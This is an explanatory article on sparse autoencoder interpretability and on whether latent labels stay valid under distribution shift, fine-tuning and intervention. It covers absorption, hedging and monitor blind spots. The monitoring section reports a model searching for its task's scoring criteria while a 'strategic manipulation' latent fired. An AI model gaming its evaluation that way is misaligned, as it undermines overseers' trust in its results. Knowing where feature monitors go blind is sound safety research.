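# Whether sparse autoencoder features stay stable under distribution shift, and how internal change can hide behind aligned outputs

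## What a sparse autoencoder is, and what it means for a feature to be stable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few learned directions. Many of the directions correspond to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. Researchers label these directions and use them to monitor, explain or steer the larger network.

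The labels come from one set of inputs and one version of the network. They may not hold on other inputs, or after someone intervenes on the network or trains it further. This matters most when the problem doesn't show in the model's behaviour. A model has aligned outputs when its outputs pass behavioural tests, and it can pass them even if its internals have changed or were never organised as the labels suggest.

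### Activations and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token at each of its layers. An activation usually has thousands of entries, called neurons. In large language models, a neuron seems rarely to stand for a single concept, and many neurons respond to unrelated mixtures of things. To explain this, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present. It also proposes that the network stores more concepts than the space has dimensions, which it calls superposition.

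A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that a concept that is present also registers faintly along the directions of others. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

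*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the recovery step as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where W holds the directions, b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a single feature of strength 1 gives a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two features. An offset of −0.31 followed by the ReLU sets all four false readings to zero. If two features that are not neighbours occur together, their directions partly cancel, so each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. After the offset and ReLU, only the absent feature has a nonzero value. The scheme therefore depends on such pairs seldom occurring together in the data.

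It is uncertain how far this carries over to large networks, as Elhage and colleagues stress. They also have no settled definition of a feature. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

### Encoding and decoding

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions from a large collection of activations. In one common design the SAE computes

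z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation and b_dec is an offset, roughly the average activation. Each row of W_enc gives the score of one unit, called a latent. b_enc adjusts the scores, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the decoder directions of the latents that TopK kept, each multiplied by its score. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both the unit and the concept it supposedly represents. We call the unit a "latent" here so that we can ask whether it matches the concept.

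In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied the TopK design, without b_enc, to GPT-4. Other versions, such as the one in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), keep both offsets.

For example, suppose x = (4, 5.25), with three latents and k = 1. The encoder rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the decoder uses the same three directions, b_dec is (1, 1), and every entry of b_enc is −0.2. Subtracting b_dec from x gives (3, 4.25). The three scores are then 2.8, 4.05 and 5.0, and TopK keeps only the largest, so z = (0, 0, 5). The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and adds b_dec to get (4, 5). The squared error is 0.0625.

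If the input changes to (2.4, 5.25), the third score drops only to 4.04, but the second is still 4.05, so the third latent goes from 5 to 0. Whether a latent fires depends on competing latents as well as its own direction. This alone gives some reason to expect problems on unfamiliar inputs.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared error over many activations (40 billion tokens' worth for the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained). With TopK, k fixes the sparsity. An older design uses a ReLU and adds a penalty to the error, minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' strengths. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. None of these objectives measures whether a latent corresponds to a concept. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely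 wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no interesting structure.

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU): the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If (1, 1) is the average in the example, the first input contributes an error of 0.2% of that baseline and the second 10%. Real SAEs leave more unexplained. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 35%. The unexplained part can affect the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, its language-modelling loss matched that of a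 model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. For each latent they discussed, Templeton and colleagues showed a few examples drawn from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. When there are millions of latents, a language model has to write the descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of text through the network and its SAE. They then showed a second model 40 activating snippets per latent, each 32 tokens long, and asked it for a description. A scoring model used the description to guess which other snippets would activate the latent. The team estimated that describing a million latents would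 cost $200.

A label made this way describes only the sampled inputs. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to be precise but miss what the latent responds to more weakly, while descriptions based on examples of every strength can be too broad to mean much. The label also depends on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. In a set of questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they were about dated historical events, and in novels they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, and random directions looked as meaningful as neurons did. Templeton and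 colleagues found SAE latents clearly easier to interpret than neurons, so the illusion may well be weaker for them, but a label based on one corpus can still fail to describe what a latent responds to in another.

Studies have also tested latents directly. A browser of automatic labels listed one latent as "third-person singular verbs", but *SAEExplainer* (2026) traced it to the word "Hates" in film titles, and new texts written to fit the old label did not activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, did not rely on labels. They had a language model write new texts resembling a latent's own examples and counted how often the latent fired. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation is an unlikely explanation, because human raters judged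 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

That is a failure rate of about 6%, which is only partly reassuring because it covers the easier part of the dictionary. The filters had already removed nearly four fifths of the sampled latents because they fired too rarely or needed longer context. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Larger dictionaries tend to divide one concept among narrower latents (splitting), and a general latent can fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead (absorption).

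### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations or latents to detect a concept. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, for example, Gao and colleagues fitted a one-variable classifier to each latent and recorded the best one.

Steering changes what a model does by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest natural value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

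Ablation instead removes a latent's contribution so that one can observe what changes. In the worked example, ablating the third latent on the first input subtracts (3, 4) from the activation, leaving (1, 1.25).

### Changed inputs and changed concepts

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs an SAE, probe or model was trained on and the inputs it is used on. Researchers call the inputs it is used on out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source than the training inputs.

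Inputs can change while the concepts in them stay the same, as when text on the same topics is in another language or comes from another website. Results from Paulo and colleagues suggest that an SAE can be sensitive to such changes. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents never fired on 10 million tokens of web text split into 256-token passages. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired. Using longer passages, of the length used in training, reduced the web-text figure to 5%, so even how the text is split counts as a shift.

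In other cases, the new inputs contain concepts that were absent or rare in the training data. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Chemical elements that appeared often in the training data almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. They estimate that an SAE needs around a billion working latents before a concept that appears once in a billion tokens gets its own. The information may still be in the reconstruction, because several broader latents can together identify a specific concept. But watching one latent will not reveal it, and relabelling the existing latents will not help.

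### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean at least four things in this literature, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another. Suppose an SAE trained on English web text has a latent labelled "dosage instructions for medicines".

Stability across retraining concerns the SAE itself. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed gives a different dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measure this stability as the probability that a similar feature reappears in an independently trained SAE. If the dosage latent reappears in nine runs out of ten, that is good evidence that the first run didn't produce it by chance. But it is no evidence of how the latent behaves on hospital notes, since all ten runs learned from the same web text and share any gaps in it.

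A latent is stable across inputs if it still fires for its concept, and only for its concept, on texts from a different source. The dosage latent would be unstable if it fired on "take two tablets daily" but stayed at zero on a nurse's "2 tabs PO BD". Real latents vary a good deal in this kind of stability. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, while *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent for "living room" that fires in English but not in French.

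For a latent to be stable under intervention, adding or removing its direction must change behaviour as its label predicts, and must keep doing so in other contexts and at other strengths. The dosage latent could fire on every dosage instruction and still fail this requirement. If the dose is also carried along other directions, ablating the latent won't change the network's answers. A match across seeds doesn't establish this kind of stability either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies count how many matched pairs pass an ablation test on the network's output, as well as how many have similar decoder directions.

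Stability across fine-tuning concerns what happens when someone trains the larger network further and applies the old SAE to the new version. After a company adapts the model for a pharmacy helpline, the dosage latent might fire on the same texts as before, but amplifying it might now produce advice to ask a pharmacist instead of a dose. A check of firing patterns would miss this change. Similarly, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

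Conversely, a dosage latent that appeared in only one run of ten might still be accurate on every text anyone tried.

### What people use the features for

Open collections of SAEs have made the method easy to apply. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of all ten models in the Gemma 3 family and recommends them for steering and for tracing the sources of a behaviour, though the team has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. According to InfoQ (2026), one key use is to inspect discrepancies between a model's output and its internal state. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Alibaba's Qwen3 models toward refusing requests, which requires stability under intervention. Other work, such as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), studies how agents (models that act through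 software tools) choose their tools. That paper uses its labels as short guides for the reader, not as definitive names.

The most demanding use is probably monitoring. During the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, periodically sampled transcripts, and flagged any in which a latent's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. An automated pipeline grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one of these, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched a file system for its task's scoring criteria.

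Anthropic trained the SAE on a single snapshot from post-training and ran its analyses on several early versions of the model, in many kinds of agentic tasks. The method therefore needs latents that stay stable across both inputs and fine-tuning. If a latent stopped firing for its concept, it would flag nothing, just as it would in a well-behaved model.

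## Theory: how sparse training splits, absorbs and merges features

A latent can fail to fire for its concept even when the network hasn't changed and the inputs are ordinary, because the failure may come from how the SAE was trained. An SAE can often improve its reconstruction and sparsity by learning latents that don't match the concepts in the activations. Large dictionaries are prone to splitting and absorption, and small ones may blend several concepts into one latent. All of these problems depend on how often concepts occur together in the training data, so they matter under distribution shift.

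### Splitting

A broad latent in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes an early example, in which a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

The sparsity penalty alone can cause this. Suppose a network represents a continuous concept, such as the time of day, as a position on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly by combining the two nearest directions. The average L1 penalty (the sum of the latents' strengths) is then 1.27. With eight evenly spaced latents it is 1.05, and with 24 it is 1.006. Each of the 24 latents fires on only 30° of the circle, compared with 180° for each of the four. The penalty therefore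 favors more, narrower latents, even though they don't improve the reconstruction and the time of day doesn't have 24 natural parts.

The benefit of adding latents shrinks quickly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle and found that tiling it more finely reduced the loss slightly. The paper warns that an SAE may use latents this way instead of using them to represent rarer features.

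A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but its limit on active latents has a similar effect. If only one latent may fire, a point at an angle θ from that latent's direction has a squared error of at least sin²θ. Keeping the error below 1% everywhere on the circle then takes 32 latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows more generally that if a feature has more dimensions than there are latents that may fire together, low error is impossible without splitting.

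SAEs trained on real networks also tile continuous concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that, for concepts such as years, each latent responds to a limited region, and the overall geometry is preserved only in the joint activity of many latents. Detecting the whole concept therefore requires finding all of those latents.

Sparsity also favours latents for combinations of concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two firing at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one fires at a time. The nine-latent dictionary therefore scores better on sparsity, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

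To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, the team trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used 2,304 "meta-latents" to reconstruct the directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE with 49,152 latents, with about four meta-latents active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

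The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of each latent unexplained. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This result may slightly overstate how well the method works, because each meta-latent's description drew on every latent that used it, including the correct one, though that was only one of about 85 on average. A follow-up, *MetaSAEs* (2026), trains the SAE with a penalty on latents that a meta-SAE can decompose. It reports that the resulting latents co-occur less and score better on automated interpretability, and that the effect grows with the penalty.

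Larger dictionaries also learn features that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues added latents from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent one, one at a time. They compared decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE, and adding these tended to reduce the reconstruction error. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller SAE had no latent. Adding latents with close matches tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice. The experiments covered only GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and did not include very large SAEs.

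### Absorption

After a clean split, the narrow latents together still cover the concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse outcome, in which the general latent survives and looks right on inspection but fails to fire on some inputs where the concept is present. This happens when concepts form a hierarchy, meaning that a child feature never occurs without its parent. For example, the word "short" never occurs without the property "starts with S".

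Their proof takes a parent f₁ and a child f₂ that are perpendicular and of length 1. An activation containing them is either f₁ or f₁ + f₂. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- Latent 1 has encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁.
- Latent 2 has encoder direction f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

When the parent occurs alone, latent 1 reads 1, latent 2 reads 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. When both occur, latent 1 reads 1 − δ and latent 2 reads 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ whatever δ is, so the reconstruction is always perfect. But the sum of the strengths in this case is 2 − δ. If both features occur with probability p₁₁ and the parent occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the expected sparsity loss is

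p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls steadily as δ rises and is lowest at δ = 1, where latent 1 no longer fires when the child is present.

The proof compares only dictionaries of this form. It also lets latent 2's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which artificially lowers the sparsity penalty because the latent can then activate less strongly. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The argument still holds with that restriction, because the penalty when both features occur is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

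An invented example, not from the paper, illustrates what happens when the inputs change. Suppose the parent feature is "dosage instructions for medicines" and the child is "dosage instructions in nursing shorthand". In the training data, the child occurs in 20% of parent cases. Without absorption, the mean L1 penalty per case is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. With full absorption and decoder directions of length 1, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × √2, or about 1.08, so training favours absorption. The parent latent then fires in 80% of parent cases, and every text that activates it fits its label.

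Suppose someone uses this SAE on hospital notes, where 80% of dosage instructions are in shorthand. The parent latent fires on only 20% of the instructions, so a monitor that uses only this latent would miss the other 80%. The FVU would not reveal the problem, because the network and the SAE have not changed and the reconstruction is still perfect.

Real concepts rarely form such a clean hierarchy, so Chanin and colleagues tried looser conditions. They trained an SAE with four latents on four synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent. Absorption was partial when the parent's strength varied between inputs. The parent latent activated at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and at 0 when the parent's strength dropped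 to 0.75. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent activated at 0.67 when both were present and at 1 when the parent was alone.

Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each input. This design has no L1 penalty, but describing two features with one latent leaves another latent free to reduce the error elsewhere. *C²R* (2026) traces both splitting and absorption to objectives that measure sparsity one input at a time. Such objectives don't require a concept to use the same latent on every input.

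### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in a real network using a concept with known right answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts listing words with their first letters, ending in a word whose letter the model had to supply. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that last word, using 80% of the vocabulary for training and the rest for testing. Then, in each Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, they found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

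None of the SAEs matched the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the chosen latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. The latents missed fewer words in SAEs with many active per token, but they produced more false positives.

One SAE had a latent, number 6510, that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. Latent 6510 didn't fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responded to variants of that word, did. The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on this word, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

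Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model still represents and uses "starts with S" on this word, even though the dictionary's latent for that property doesn't fire.

The team also defined an absorption rate, which is the fraction of the words the probe classifies correctly that show absorption. A word counts if no latent for its letter fires and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest ablation effect. The rate probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the concept together. It also can't measure absorption after layer 17, since by then the model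 has moved the letter information away from the word.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of open ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy because a given word always starts with the same letter. Looser hierarchies gave weaker absorption in the synthetic tests, so the rates for a concept like deception could differ considerably.

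### Does splitting reveal real structure?

Narrow latents may often be an improvement. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". Using both latents noticeably improved detection of the letter. A researcher who finds both loses nothing and gains a distinction that is useful for some purposes. The 657 new latents that Leask and colleagues found also suggest that larger dictionaries capture real information.

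This seems right about particular cases, but it doesn't show that splits generally follow distinctions the network makes. In the circle example, a finer division lowers the training loss even though the concept has no parts. A split may therefore reflect either the network or how the training texts happen to cluster. For instance, a network could have a single direction for harmful intent while a large SAE divides the texts that express it into dozens of small groups. Even if those groups had clear labels, we couldn't tell from the labels whether the network itself distinguishes between them.

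Settling this takes evidence from the network itself. The ablation on "short", for example, suggested that the network was using a general direction even though the general latent had not fired. Evidence for the opposite conclusion would be that removing each of two narrow concepts changes the network's behaviour in a different way. Without such evidence, it seems unwise to assume that narrow latents that together cover a concept in the training data will also cover it in other data.

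### Merging correlated concepts

Wide dictionaries can split and absorb features, while narrow ones have a different problem, called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents blends correlated concepts. The reconstruction error causes this blending, so it can occur even without a sparsity penalty. The blending is in the dictionary, though a network can also entangle concepts in its own activations.

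If the same invented parent and child share a single latent that points exactly along f₁, the reconstruction misses f₂ whenever the child appears, and the mean squared error is 0.2. Tilting the latent 13° towards f₂ raises the error slightly when the parent appears alone and lowers it much more when both appear. The mean error falls to 0.153, the lowest possible for one direction. The tilted latent's component along f₂ is 0.24 times its component along f₁. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on features with the same proportions, they measured a ratio of about a quarter.

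The best tilt depends on the training data. If the child were present in 80% of parent cases, the best tilt would be 41°, and the latent would be a nearly equal blend of parent and child. A latent trained at 20% and then used on data at 80% has a mean error of 0.45, about three times its error in training. In this small example, the shift that absorption hid completely shows up in the reconstruction error.

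This blending can happen even when concepts don't form a hierarchy. When two features tended not to occur together, the one-latent SAE mixed in a negative amount of the second, which lowered the latent's activation whenever that feature was present. A stronger L1 penalty did not help with this or with the hierarchy, because the blending doesn't make the latent fire more often. It did help when features were only mildly correlated. When the features were independent, the latent did not mix in the second feature, but the decoder offset included it at a strength of 0.2, which was how often it occurred in training, so the offset also depends on training frequencies.

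If an old latent contains a little of some missing concept, giving that concept its own latent should remove it from the old one. The team used this idea to look for hedging in language models. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the extended SAE and an unextended copy. They then measured how much the old decoder directions had changed along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. The change was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried.

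In one case, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. They expect hedging in nearly all language-model SAEs, since a model probably has more concepts than any dictionary has latents, but they haven't tested this on larger models or wider SAEs.

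A sparsity penalty can also lead to merging when several children of one parent occur together. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider k children present at once, such as several fruits in one sentence. Each child is the shared parent direction plus a part of its own, of length α. Giving each child a latent costs λk, where λ is the price of one active latent, and leaves no error. A single latent for the parent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

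λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

The paper calls this outcome absorption, but here the parent replaces the children, which is the reverse of what happened to "short". When only one child is present at a time, the parent latent can never have the lower loss, so the SAE learns the children's latents. With α = 0.5, the threshold for λ is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four. If λ is 0.4, inputs with two fruits favour a latent for each fruit, and inputs with four favour one latent for fruit in general. Two corpora about the same things could therefore lead to different dictionaries just because one contains more lists.

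The formula compares only these two extremes. TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched roughly where it predicts in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from real networks is thinner because it comes from one small model, Pythia-160m. Zhang and colleagues also found that their preregistered measure depended mostly on the number of children, so they replaced it. They settled on the replacement before testing it on new families of words, where it held up.

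### Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy

Widening a dictionary reduces merging but increases absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing one width by training several nested dictionaries at once. The main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, uses five nested dictionaries, made up of the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and training minimises the sum of the five errors.

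Suppose the parent latent in the invented example is in the inner dictionary and the child latent is only in the outer one. If the parent latent doesn't fire when the child is present, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing in those cases, and its mean error rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Without a separate inner dictionary, the parent latent's failure to fire added no reconstruction error.

The measured gains are large. The comparison below is with a BatchTopK SAE, at an average of 40 active latents per token.

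| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating concepts. Ablating the latents for one class of text impaired that class's classifier more, and the other classifiers less, than it did with other designs. On almost all measures, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas other designs often got worse. Their reconstruction is slightly worse and training takes about 50% longer, but this seems worthwhile for most uses of labelled latents.

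However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they merge concepts. In the example, the inner latent can reduce its error by tilting towards the child, just as the single latent did. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They also noticed that absorption subtracts some of the child's direction from the parent's encoder, while hedging adds some. Giving the inner errors less weight might therefore make the two effects cancel. With one synthetic parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner error gave almost perfect latents.

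On Gemma 2 2B, they trained ten SAEs for each setting. Weighting each level at about 0.75 of the next larger one beat both standard and Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks while keeping absorption low. Heavier inner weights did better on a benchmark for removing spurious correlations, and they could not explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every group of concepts. Since the amount of hedging depends on how often concepts occur together, a balance that suits one corpus may not suit another. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that another training run will produce the same features.

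Another remedy is to disrupt co-occurrence patterns in the text during training. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) does this and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The paper suggests that absorption and poor performance on unfamiliar inputs both come from training objectives that leave room for shortcuts. The parent-and-child example makes this plausible for absorption, but less absorption doesn't by itself show that the latents will still work on new inputs.

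## Theory: why a dictionary fitted to one set of inputs misses directions used on another

Absorption can make a latent fail even when the reconstruction is perfect, but the reconstruction can also get worse on unfamiliar text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025) reports results for an SAE trained on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B's activations on educational web pages. The SAE explained 72% of the variance on general web text, 69% on United Nations debates, 57% on chemistry texts and 46% on Russian texts. The language model was the same throughout, so on the Russian texts it must have been using directions that the dictionary covered poorly.

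*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that new inputs concentrate the activations along different directions, while the dictionary still points along the old ones.

### The faithfulness gap

The second-moment matrix of the activations is M = E[hhᵀ], where h is an activation and E is the average over a set of inputs. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀMu is the average squared size of the activations along u, or their energy in that direction. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, and their energies are the eigenvalues, ordered λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d.

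The active subspace is the space spanned by the top r eigenvectors, where the researcher chooses r. A projection onto it, written Π, keeps the part of an activation that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. Π_ID is the projection for the training inputs and Π_OOD the one for the new inputs. The dictionary also gets an r-dimensional subspace, made up of the directions along which its decoder directions are most concentrated (the top r left singular vectors of W_dec), with projection Π_dec. Lim and colleagues define the faithfulness gap as

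Δ = ‖Π_OOD − Π_dec‖_F

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals √(2 Σ sin²θᵢ), where the θᵢ are the angles between the two subspaces. It is 0 when they coincide and √(2r) when they are perpendicular.

In a two-dimensional example with r = 1, the training activations have energy 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. A dictionary with a single horizontal direction captures 9 of the 10 units and loses 1. The new inputs have the same two energies, but along axes rotated by 30°. The horizontal direction now captures only 9 cos²30° + 1 sin²30° = 7 units and loses 3, while a direction rotated by the same 30° would lose only 1. The gap between the two directions is √(2 sin²30°), or about 0.71.

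### Two bounds and what they assume

One result limits how far a given shift can rotate the active subspace:

‖Π_OOD − Π_ID‖_F ≤ (2/γ_ID) ‖M_OOD − M_ID‖_F

Here γ_ID is the eigengap, λ_r − λ_{r+1}, on the training inputs, and it must be above zero. In the example it is 8 and the two matrices differ by 5.66, so the limit is 1.41, twice the true gap between the subspaces. The result gives no lower limit. If the new inputs doubled every activation, M would change a great deal but the active subspace would not move. The bound applies to the training inputs' active subspace, so if the dictionary's subspace differs from it, the distance between those two must be added to the limit.

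Another result connects the gap to a loss L, the energy that a projection discards on the new inputs:

(γ_OOD/2) Δ² ≤ L(Π_dec) − L(Π_OOD) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²

The eigenvalues here are those of the new inputs, and γ_OOD must be positive. In the example both sides equal 2, which is the extra loss. With thousands of dimensions the two sides can differ greatly. If the directions just inside and just outside the active subspace have nearly the same energy, exchanging them makes the gap large but adds almost no loss.

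L also differs from the SAE's own error, because a projection uses the best combination of directions in the subspace, whereas an SAE uses only the few latents its encoder selects. The dictionaries in these experiments have 32 times as many directions as the activations have dimensions, so in principle they can probably reach every part of the space. But Π_dec reflects only where the decoder directions are concentrated. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a small L does not guarantee a good sparse reconstruction or accurate results when latents are ablated.

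### Measuring the gap

Researchers first tested the idea on a small network with 256 hidden units by gradually rotating and stretching its input distribution. The gap and the reconstruction error both grew with the shift. This confirms that the mechanism can operate, but the experiment was designed to produce a rotation.

The language-model experiments used GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. For each, the team trained a TopK SAE and a transcoder, which works like an SAE but reconstructs a processing block's output from its input. The new inputs were web text newer than the models' training data, companies' financial filings, and prompts designed to induce hallucinations. The table gives the distance from each dictionary's subspace to the active subspace on each kind of text. With r = 64, the largest possible distance is 11.31.

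| Dictionary | Training text | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The active subspace does move between datasets. At the layer where the GPT-2 SAE operates, the distances Lim and colleagues report imply that the active subspace for training text overlaps by 82% with the one for later web text, but by only 17% with the one for financial filings. The transcoders fit the rest of the account fairly well, since they start closer to the training text and end much further from the filings.

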